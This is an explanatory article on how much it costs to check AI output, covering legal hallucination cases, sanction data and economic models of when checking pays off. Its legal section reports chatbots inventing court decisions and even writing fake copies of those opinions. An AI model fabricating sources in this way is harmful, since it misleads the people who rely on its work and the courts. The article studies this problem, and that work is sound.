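# The cost of checking AI output and the user as the last safeguard

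## What it means to make the user the last check

The user is the last check on an AI system when nobody else examines an output before someone acts on it. Most people who use chatbots, AI search and AI writing tools are in this position. They are end users, meaning people who receive an AI system's output and act on it, as consumers or at work. The system has a provider, the company that makes it, and often a deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or a law firm. Both may test the system in general, but usually neither reads the answer that a particular user gets.

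Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, show what being the last check involves. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected thousands of them over 40 days in March and April 2026, while NASA was preparing and launching its Artemis II mission. One Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. The pages cited beside it describe a flyby, in which the spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. The summary appears within seconds of the search, but a reader who did not already know better had to open the sources and compare them with it to find the mistake.

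That comparison takes a while. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims, about 13 per answer, and the median Overview cited eight pages. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted over 4.1% and did not address another 7.0%. An average answer therefore contains one or two claims that its sources do not support, though some of these may still be true. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) timed members of the public as they judged AI answers about popular science articles. People who could search the full article took 45.8 seconds per answer on average. If each claim took that long, checking all 13 would take about ten minutes.

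This rough figure combines two different studies and is probably too low. Irons and colleagues timed people who had the one relevant article beside the answer, whereas someone checking an Overview has eight pages and must work out which are relevant to each claim. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used purpose-built software to check claims in data-driven articles. They took 24.3 minutes on average to reach six verdicts, or about four minutes each. At that rate, thirteen claims would take most of an hour.

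### Why checking and producing differ in cost

Verification cost is the time, effort, skill and access that a person needs to find out whether an AI output is right. It has no fixed relation to the effort of producing the output, because producing and checking involve different work. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so its mistakes tend to look reasonable. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the mathematician John D. Cook says that a model asked for the capital of Illinois might wrongly answer Chicago but would not answer Seattle. Readers can therefore tell little about whether an answer is true from how it looks, and they have to find evidence elsewhere. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) adds that the author of a scientific paper builds its argument once, while every later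 reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

Slow human reading only partly explains why checking costs more than writing. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, used AI for both writing and fact-checking and compared the costs. An article by the model Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 US cents to write and 17.89 cents to fact-check, 13 times as much. For the cheapest writing models, fact-checking cost more than 100 times as much as writing. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost on average. The fact-checker had to find and read evidence that the writer didn't need.

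Other tasks are easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Similarly, a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, yet any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Wei also includes tasks without this advantage. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it on a population would take years.

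In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham separates properties that human judgment settles, which are easy to verify, from properties that depend on facts about the world, which are hard to verify. A picture used as an illustration is right if it looks right to the person who asked for it, so a glance is enough to check it. Synthetic speech takes a little longer because somebody has to listen to it. But whether two drugs are safe to take together, or whether a contract clause is enforceable, does not depend on how the answer seems to the reader.

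Preparation can make checking easier. A maths answer takes seconds to mark with an answer key, and a programmer who already has a good set of tests can run new code against them without reading every line. Some problems come with what Cook, in *Automation and Validation* (2025), calls certificates, evidence that lets anyone confirm a solution with far less effort than it took to find. But somebody has to write the tests, and tests that miss a case will pass faulty code. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) divides the work into three parts: making an output checkable, running the check, and establishing that the check deserves trust. A user who sees that all tests have passed has spent very little effort running the check and may have done nothing to establish that the tests deserve trust.

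The difficulty of checking also depends on who is doing it. An experienced programmer can usually find the faults in code they could have written themselves, while a beginner may not be able to judge the same code however long they spend on it. *Caveat Lector* (2024), on language models in legal practice, raises the same problem for people without legal training, who cannot improve a prompt step by step if they cannot assess the responses.

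Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put expertise and delay into one formula. In simplified notation, the cost of verifying a task is

cost to verify = w(S) × t / S

where *t* is the time the truth takes to show itself, *S* is the checker's stock of relevant experience, and *w(S)* is the price of that checker's time, which rises with experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds and a bad venture investment after years, so *t* varies enormously from task to task. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often foresee how a thing will turn out. It also makes the hour dearer: if doubling *S* more than doubles *w*, the expert's check is quicker than the novice's and still costs more. Catalini and colleagues argue that the first widely adopted AI products clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could verify those outputs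 in seconds. That is plausible for images and for short code. It fits factual answers badly, as the thirteen claims in an ordinary Overview suggest, unless "verify" means only seeing that the reply is fluent and on topic.

Access is the most easily overlooked part of verification cost. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*. Of the 385 whose answers they could classify, 43.1% reported infrastructural problems, which include expensive mobile data, unreliable networks and older devices. Where local reference works are scarce and the good databases are behind paywalls, checking a model's answer takes longer and costs more, even if the answer was free.

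### Four steps, and the errors that get through

A user stops an error only if they suspect that something may be wrong, check it, recognise the error when they see the evidence, and correct it. If any of these steps fails, the error gets through.

People who check AI output only when something looks wrong won't check it if all its errors are hard to spot, as Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about their checking, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. A rule can prompt checks without suspicion, and some respondents check everything as a matter of routine or because their employer requires it.

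Users who doubt an AI's output may still decide not to take the time to check it. One respondent skipped the check because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

The user must then recognize the error, and may fail to do so even with the evidence on the screen. Irons and colleagues found that people judged lists and summaries less accurately than single facts, such as the location of a study. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable and gets a confident reply with citations to precedent. The worker may not know what a sound answer looks like. Stein considers it worse that the worker may never learn of a mistake, because nothing about the reply feels wrong.

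Correcting an error is often the easy part, but the user must have the right answer, or be free to drop the wrong one, before acting on the output, for example by sending an email.

A short formula ties the steps together:

**escape rate = error rate × (1 − check rate × catch rate)**

The error rate is the share of outputs that contain a mistake that matters. The check rate is the share of outputs that the user makes some effort to verify, which covers the first two steps. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user recognises as wrong, among those the user checks, and it covers recognition. Multiplying the check rate by the catch rate gives the share of errors that the user stops. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and that someone uses uncorrected. The formula assumes that users correct every error they catch.

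In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The user checks 40% of the answers and recognises half of the errors among those. The user therefore checks 40 of the wrong answers and catches 20, so 80 get through. The escape rate is 0.10 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.08, or 8%, compared with 10% with no checking. If the user checked every answer but were no better at spotting mistakes, 5% would still escape. Getting below 5% would require a user who spots more of the errors or an assistant that makes fewer.

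The arithmetic also holds only if users are equally likely to check right and wrong answers. A user who is good at spotting suspicious answers checks a larger share of the wrong ones and does better than the formula predicts. Users do worse if they trust fluent errors and spend their effort checking odd-looking answers that turn out to be correct.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

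Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Irons and colleagues call these by their older names, misuse and disuse, and trace them to too much and too little trust. The escape rate measures only overreliance. A user who rejects every answer has an escape rate of zero but gets nothing from the tool, so a low escape rate doesn't prove that a user and an assistant work well together.

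Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces in a discussion of hiring software. The term comes from a research programme on cockpits and control rooms. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two forms of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In Skitka's flight simulation, this meant ignoring a gauge in the red zone because no message had announced it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In the simulation, this meant obeying a message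 that the gauges contradicted.

Medicine is a closer parallel to office software. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. But correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors, which is why hospitals want such systems.

People can make both kinds of error with AI assistants. A reader who repeats an assistant's false claim that Artemis II orbits the Moon commits an error of commission. A manager who asks for the risks in a contract and looks no further than a summary that leaves one out commits an error of omission. Comparing each sentence of the summary with the contract would not reveal the missing risk. Automation bias is a way of reaching a decision, while overreliance is the outcome of accepting a wrong output. A careful user who reads the sources but misjudges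 them can therefore still overrely, while a careless user who follows a correct answer has not overrelied.

### End users and trained overseers

Much writing on "human oversight" is about someone an organisation employs to watch an AI system, rather than the user. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, which requires an organisation to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in its structure. It separates a task layer, where people use the AI system to get work done, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and step in. One person can belong to both layers, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also overrides and reports its errors.

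The conditions for successful oversight resemble the user's four steps. Signs of trouble must be available, and the overseer must notice them, interpret them correctly, and have the authority, the skill and a workable way to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a similar list from earlier work: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. It notes that domain experts, or people trained to detect AI failures, typically fill the overseer's role.

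An end user at home can ignore an answer but may be able to do little else on the list. Nobody chose this person for the job or set aside hours for it, and people usually ask the assistant because they lack the time or knowledge that checking requires. Results from trained overseers therefore can't be assumed to apply to end users. Professionals who use AI in their own field fall somewhere in between, since they have an overseer's expertise but often lack the time.

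People who accept this description of the problem still disagree about the remedy. Some hold that users should check, because they choose to act on the output. Others answer that not checking is often reasonable, since below a certain error rate a check takes more effort than it can be expected to save. A more practical group wants to make checking easier through better sources, tools and interfaces. Others would move the check to providers, deployers or machines. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, supports moving the check in that setting, favouring review by a named tutor before release over leaving the job to students.

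## The case for holding users responsible for checking

AI companies, professional bodies and courts have mostly agreed that the person who uses an AI system's output should check it. ChatGPT displays a standing notice that it can make mistakes. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use require users to evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it, with human review where appropriate. Bar associations and judges also tell lawyers to check AI output, and judges can punish those who don't.

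One reason is that users know what an answer is for. A provider may see a question about notice periods in employment contracts, but it usually can't tell whether a student is revising for an exam or an employee is about to resign. A mistake might lose the student a mark and the employee a month's pay. The user can judge how carefully to check the answer, whereas the provider would have to guess.

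Providers also cannot foresee every use. The maker of a drug-interaction checker can test it against known interactions, but people use a general chatbot for court filings and wedding speeches, and they find new uses after its release. Testing can lower the error rate across many answers without showing whether a given answer suits the user's purpose. Someone has to judge that, and often only the user is in a position to do so.

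Holding users responsible also gives them a reason to take care. A lawyer who could blame the software for false citations would have less reason to spend an hour looking for them. Bryan Garner, an authority on legal writing, thinks that a lawyer who has paid a financial penalty is unlikely to skip citation checks again.

Another argument is that adults should be free to choose their own risks. Someone who wants a recipe may prefer a quick answer that is occasionally wrong to a slow or expensive one that is more reliable. If providers had to guarantee every answer, they would probably refuse more questions, and people content to take the risk would lose a useful tool.

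That argument covers only the risks that users take for themselves. In a ruling reported in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York judge Linda Kevins warned that false citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. *AI Debt* (2026) describes the same problem in offices and universities, where colleagues and teachers have to repair documents that others produced with AI and did not check. In these cases, the argument for holding users responsible is that it is unfair to save time by leaving other people to deal with the errors.

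Professionals already answer for their juniors' work, and Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, tells lawyers to treat every AI document as a draft from "a first-day clerk". The comparison is limited because a supervising lawyer learns over months which trainee is careless with quotations, while AI models change continuously, sometimes under the same version name. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) therefore warns that past experience with a tool is not always a useful guide to how it will perform.

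### What the law requires of lawyers

Law is a good test of this view because lawyers have an explicit duty to check, and judges often publish what went wrong when lawyers did not.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the duty of competence. Lawyers must review anything they submit to a court, including its citations, and correct any errors. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not reread every contract when using it to summarise a larger set. The opinion is advisory because each state sets the binding rules for its own lawyers.

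In *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), England's High Court considered two cases of actual or suspected AI use. In one, a barrister's argument about emergency housing cited a case called *El Gendi*, which does not exist. The citation number beside the name belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates, so anyone who looked up the number would have found the mistake.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have "a professional duty therefore to check the accuracy of such research". They must compare it with authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it does to those who rely on a trainee's work. The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to make sure that everyone providing legal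 services understands and meets these duties, and said that courts would ask in future whether they had done so.

The court can respond to a breach with public criticism, a costs order, referral to a regulator or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It can also start contempt proceedings, but only against someone who knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so negligence is not enough. New Law Journal (2025) reported that the two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases did not face contempt proceedings.

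American federal judges often rely on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets them sanction lawyers and unrepresented parties for misrepresenting law or facts. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* summarises. Two lawyers with a limited research subscription turned to ChatGPT and filed at least six invented decisions. When the court questioned the cases, they submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

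Courts have since become less patient. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training, writing that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", according to AFP. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in a precedential order that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason", according to the law firm Steptoe.

### Whether sanctions make lawyers check

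Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions that deal with hallucinations, meaning material that an AI system invented. The database had 2,334 cases when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) covered it on 23 November 2026.

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. It leaves out mere allegations, apart from some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It also leaves out false citations that no judge noticed. People without lawyers account for most of the cases, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The total therefore does not measure how many lawyers failed to check or how many false citations reached a court.

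Critics think the growth in cases shows that current sanctions are too weak. The legal software company Vaquill, in its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), used Charlotin's data to count 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, reviewed Rule 11 decisions against lawyers and found fines of $250 to $7,500, which he argues have failed to deter. Judge Manasco, whose order appears in Law360's *Courts 'Turning Up The Heat' On AI Fake Citation Sanctions*, called reprimands and modest fines "insufficient deterrents".

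False citations have also continued in Britain since *Ayinde*. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports that he knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed ones by late October 2026. A Guardian report from November 2026, which *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) reproduces in part, describes a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search.

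A rising count of filings with false citations does not prove that lawyers are checking less, because they are also using AI more. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work. Hicks reports that use among summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, rose from 80% to 96% in a year. To test deterrence, one would need the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a false citation. If lawyers made 1,000 such filings in one year, 20 with false citations, and 5,000 the next, 50 with false citations, the count would more than double while the share fell from 2% to 1%.

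Courts do not generally record which filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the real error rate is unknown. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from another legal software company, compares about 955 documented cases with some 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or roughly one in 42,000. But many of the 40 million may have involved no AI, so the figure is weak evidence of how carefully AI users check. Vaquill's figures show growth but lack a denominator. At the pace of early October, 2026 would end with about 2.2 times as many US decisions involving lawyers as 2025, but the error rate would have risen only if AI-assisted filings had grown by less than that.

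The latest worldwide figures are falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The counts for recent quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

Penalties rose shortly before the count fell. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) puts them at about $145,000 for the first quarter, almost all in March. The timing would fit deterrence, but the count would also fall if tools invented fewer citations and lawyers checked as much as before. Some errors may also have become harder to detect. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February 2026 statement by the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that the problem now often takes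 the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. A judge can discover an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real case to find that it does not support the argument.

There is little direct evidence about lawyers' behaviour. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) asserts that sanctions keep lawyers checking because missing an error is worse for them than the effort of checking, but it does not measure how often they check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. Seeing an error may have made them careful, or careful students may find more errors.

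Some lawyers know the risk and still do not check. internetcases' *Immigration attorney hit with sanctions for using Claude* describes a lawyer who was ill with a respiratory infection while working on an expedited timetable to stop a client's deportation. The lawyer knew that AI tools hallucinate but filed a brief without verifying its quotations, and the court found bad faith. A heavier fine might persuade such a lawyer to turn down the work or ask for help, but it would not give them more time to check before the deadline.

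### The verification-value paradox

Checking everything may also use up the time that AI saves. Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any efficiency gained from AI in legal practice brings a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, which often leaves little net value. His reasoning is that AI tools cannot distinguish true statements from false ones and do not reliably show how they reached them, so a lawyer who is responsible for every statement has to check them all. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the idea a hypothesis and says that lawyers may still find AI useful in some contexts.

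The fullest reply to Yuvaraj is *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), published on the Canadian legal website Slaw. It argues that lawyers already verify juniors' memos, expert reports and their partners' drafts, so checking is part of the job with or without AI. It adds that editing a decent first draft is faster than writing from scratch. It also says that Yuvaraj relies on old hallucination studies and offers no measurements of lawyers' time.

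The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let *D* be the time it takes to draft a document without AI and *V* the time it takes to check that draft, and let *d* and *v* be the corresponding times with AI. AI saves time only if

D − d > v − V

The left side is the drafting time saved, and the right side is the extra checking time. Yuvaraj expects the extra checking to cancel most of the saving. Slaw answers that *V* was never zero and that AI saves substantial drafting time. Suppose a memo takes five hours to draft and one to check without AI, but one hour to draft and three to check with it. The lawyer saves two hours. If checking the AI draft took five hours, the lawyer would save nothing. Neither Yuvaraj nor Slaw gives measured hours to show which example is more typical.

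A commenter on the Slaw article, a lawyer with more than three decades in practice, objects that AI creates a new kind of checking. Lawyers who find cases in textbooks and citation indexes know that the cases exist, but with an AI draft they may spend a long time searching for a case that does not exist.

Software can now do much of that search. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether GPT-5 could find them with access to legal databases and the web. It caught every non-existent citation and 84.0% of the real cases that the briefs misrepresented, but only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Tools like this weaken the commenter's objection, but they do not remove the need to read the cases, since the software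 missed about one misrepresentation in six.

The paradox is most convincing for core legal work, where every authority matters. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes the burden of verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core work. Under Opinion 512, lawyers may also check less after testing a tool. But *From Process to Evidence* points out that a lawyer who cannot run such a test must either verify everything or accept significant risk. A large firm can pay someone to compare a tool's summaries with hundreds of contracts, but a lawyer working alone probably can't, and so saves less time by using AI.

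### Consumers without a lawyer's means

A lawyer has training, usually has access to legal databases and can often charge for the time spent checking. People who represent themselves in court need accurate law just as much but may have none of these advantages. Liu and colleagues note that many American court opinions are available only through paid services such as Westlaw and Lexis. Because Canada has CanLII, a free nationwide database, they argue that Canadian courts can reasonably expect even unrepresented people to verify that a case exists. Hicks describes the free checking tools that the nonprofit Free Law Project builds in the United States. Such tools help with access, but users still have to judge whether a real case supports their argument.

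Few consumers seem to do this checking. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority verified the advice by comparing several AI models, and some asked a Reddit community before acting. Most accounts mentioned no checking, though some of those people may have checked without saying so. The study concludes that AI legal advice shifts verification "to those least equipped to bear it".

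Courts already treat lawyers and non-lawyers differently. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases over the previous year in which judges responded to false material with sanctions or warnings. Six involved people without lawyers, and the judges did not fine them heavily. One of these litigants said he had no access to specialised legal tools.

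The arguments about context and free choice apply to consumers too. A tenant knows better than OpenAI whether a question about eviction is urgent, and may decide that a chatbot is better than no advice. The comparison with supervising a junior does not fit, because the tenant is more like a lawyer's client, who is not expected to check the lawyer's citations. A duty to check is reasonable if the tenant can look up the rule on a free official website, but much less reasonable if checking requires a paid database and legal training.

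Providers give consumers a notice instead of training, and the evidence that notices make people check is weak. In an online experiment with 419 participants, people who saw a warning rated hallucinated answers as less accurate. But rating an answer in a study takes much less effort than looking for evidence against it. For this reason, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. TechRepublic's report on the review, *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), says that warnings do not prove that users will check an answer before acting on it.

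Some users may even find a disclaimer reassuring. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants saw information with disclaimers in three domains, one of them AI. Trust was lowest for AI but still above the midpoint of the scale, and the AI disclaimers did not make people more cautious than the others did. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. Participants familiar with AI interfaces also seemed to have stopped noticing the warnings. The comparison between domains cannot show how much people would have trusted the same AI answers without a disclaimer.

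A warning inside an answer might be harder to ignore than a permanent notice at the edge of the screen, but such warnings have become rare in answers to medical questions. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that put 500 health questions to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. Only about 1% of the outputs from 2025 included a warning that the model was not qualified to give medical advice.

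## The case that not checking is often reasonable

A group of economists and computer scientists argues that many users who skip checks are weighing time against risk about right, because a check takes time on every output, most outputs are fine, and a missed mistake may do the user little harm. They reject the assumption behind warnings and professional duties that a skipped check is a lapse a better informed or more conscientious user would avoid. If they are right, telling people to check more will mostly fail, since it changes neither how long a check takes nor what the user loses by missing an error.

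Testing whether an output is "not worth checking" requires a definition of the phrase. The clearest definition comes from a model of how long a sensible person would look for an error that may not be there.

### How long a check should take

The independent researcher Solomon Lijo sets out the model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). A user receives an AI draft, such as a one-page brief with figures from company filings, and decides how many minutes to spend checking it. Lijo counts everything in minutes, including the trouble that a mistake causes later. In slightly simplified notation, the model has four quantities:

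- *q* is the AI's error rate.
- *k* is the average time it takes to find a mistake that is there.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair a mistake once the user has found it.
- *c* is the time that a missed mistake costs later, whoever has to deal with it.

The model also needs a rule for how searching turns into finding. Lijo assumes that someone who checks for *V* minutes finds an existing mistake with probability

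1 − e^(−V/k)

This is exponential detection. If *k* is five minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of mistakes, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%. Each further five minutes finds 63% of the remaining mistakes, as when someone searches steadily without getting a better idea of where they are.

The expected cost of a draft is the checking time, plus the repair if the user finds a mistake, plus the later damage if the user misses it. Collecting the terms gives

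expected cost = V + qR + q(c − R) × e^(−V/k)

Only the first and last terms depend on *V*. One more minute of checking costs a minute, and it reduces the last term at a rate of q(c − R)/k × e^(−V/k). That saving is largest at the start and shrinks as the check goes on. The user should stop when another minute of checking saves only a minute, which happens when

V = k × ln(q/q*), where q* = k/(c − R)

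and ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity *q\** is the checking threshold. If the error rate is below it, even the first moment of checking costs more than it is expected to save, and the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, checking a draft takes five minutes on average, repairing a mistake takes ten, and missing one wastes 600. Checking therefore saves time on average only if more than 5/590, or about 0.85%, of the AI's drafts contain a mistake. Below that rate, the user should not check, even though a missed mistake would waste ten hours.

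The mathematics is much older than AI assistants. Bernard Koopman set out the exponential detection law in a 1946 report for the US Navy, and in 1957 he worked out how to divide a limited search effort among the places where a target might be. Lijo credits Koopman with the formula, which covers the special case of a single place to search.

### Better models and cheaper checks

A user who follows the formula misses a fraction *q\*/q* of the mistakes. Multiplying that by the error rate *q* gives an escape rate of *q\**, whatever the error rate is. The table shows the calculation for Lijo's example.

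| Error rate | Best checking time | Share of mistakes found | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

A user who switches from an AI that errs 20% of the time to one that errs 1% of the time spends 15 fewer minutes checking each draft, but just as many mistakes get through. Fewer get through only once the error rate falls below the threshold at which the user stops checking altogether.

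Making checks easier reduces mistakes. If better sources or tools halved *k* to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.42%, and half as many mistakes would go undetected. At an error rate of 5%, the best length for a check would also fall from 8.9 minutes to 6.2. Close to the threshold, easier checking can make the best check longer, because checking was barely worthwhile before and is now more so. In Lijo's example, this happens at error rates below about 2.3%.

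These results depend on exponential detection. When Lijo tried curves on which detection speeds up or slows down during the check, the logarithmic formula no longer held and the escape rate varied with the error rate. The threshold can also disappear, because a quick glance is worth making at any error rate if the first few seconds of looking are by far the most productive.

The model also assumes that the user reads for a fixed time. If the user instead stops at the first mistake, they miss a mistake in 0.60% of drafts when the AI errs 30% of the time and in 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time, so in this case a more accurate AI leads to slightly more missed mistakes. A weaker result holds for every detection curve: believing that the AI errs less often never leads a user to check for longer, and usually leads them to check for less time.

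Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is convenient because an experimenter can tell it the error rate. The reviewer could look up any of nine figures in a draft. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and a missed mistake as ten hours, so checking all nine was worthwhile once the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. When Lijo gave the rate as 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in just over half, and from 10% upwards it always did. The threshold was close to 4.5%, but the gradual increase in checking time did not appear, since 96% of reviews involved either no lookups or all nine. The experiment shows that a reviewer can act on these time estimates when given them, but it is not evidence that people do.

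### When other people bear most of the cost

Lijo's *c* includes the time everyone loses, while a self-interested user counts only their own. An office worker who sends a client a wrong figure may spend an hour apologising and correcting it, while the client and several colleagues spend the other nine of the ten hours undoing decisions based on it.

Suppose the user bears 60 of the 600 minutes and also does the checking and any repairs. The user's own threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, about twelve times the threshold for everyone together. If the AI errs 5% of the time, the user saves time by not checking. The first minute of a check would save an expected 27 seconds for the user and more than five minutes for everyone together.

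The table shows how far the two interests diverge by comparing the totals for no check with those for the 8.9-minute check that is best for everyone at an error rate of 5%.

| Expected minutes per draft | No check | 8.9-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| User's checking and repairs | 0 | 9.3 |
| User's share of missed mistakes | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| **User's total** | **3.0** | **9.8** |
| Other people's share of missed mistakes | 27.0 | 4.6 |
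| **Everyone's total** | **30.0** | **14.4** |

Checking cuts the total cost by more than half but more than triples the user's own cost, so a user who skips it has not reasoned badly. Whether the choice is also defensible depends on what the user owes the client, and the previous section's argument about people who save time at others' expense fully applies here.

A better model also has a different effect when other people bear part of the harm from a mistake. This user checks nothing at any error rate up to 10%, so every mistake gets through, and lowering the rate from 8% to 4% halves the number that do. The finding that better models save only time applies to users who bear most of the harm from their mistakes. For other users, there is a wide range of error rates, here from 0.85% to 10%, in which checking is worthwhile overall but the user has too little at stake to do it.

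A notice that an AI "can make mistakes" doesn't change *k*, *R* or the user's share of *c*, and most users already know that *q* is above zero. The notice could help only by persuading someone that the error rate is above their own threshold. A legal sanction, however, raises the user's share of *c*. If the user had to bear 300 of the 600 minutes, the threshold would drop from 10% to 1.7%. But users will discount a penalty by the chance of escaping it, so a heavy fine that courts rarely impose may add little.

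A simpler model leads to the same place without any search theory. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2026), Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues consider someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. Solving takes effort, a right answer earns a reward and a wrong one incurs a penalty. The person does better by accepting whenever

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort / (reward + penalty)

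If the effort is worth 10 pence and the reward and penalty add up to £1, accepting the AI's answer is the better choice even when the AI is ten percentage points less accurate than the person. The person in this model relies on the less accurate AI despite knowing both accuracies exactly. Holstein and colleagues also found in an experiment that bonuses for independent work reduced reliance on the AI.

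### How small differences can change a worker's behaviour

Employers face this split whenever staff use AI, because the firm usually loses more from a mistake than the employee does. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and who can then check the AI's result or pass it on unchecked. The worker chooses whichever option is best for the worker, and the paper calculates what that choice is worth to the employer.

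In their example, the worker is 75% accurate and the AI is 65% accurate. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, who gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. A worker who is poor at checking might need 2.5 points of effort to do the task by hand. Handing it to the AI unchecked lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 points but saves 2.5, for a net gain of 1.1. The employer loses 2.6 points from the extra failures and gains 0.75 from the reduced effort, for a net loss of 1.85.

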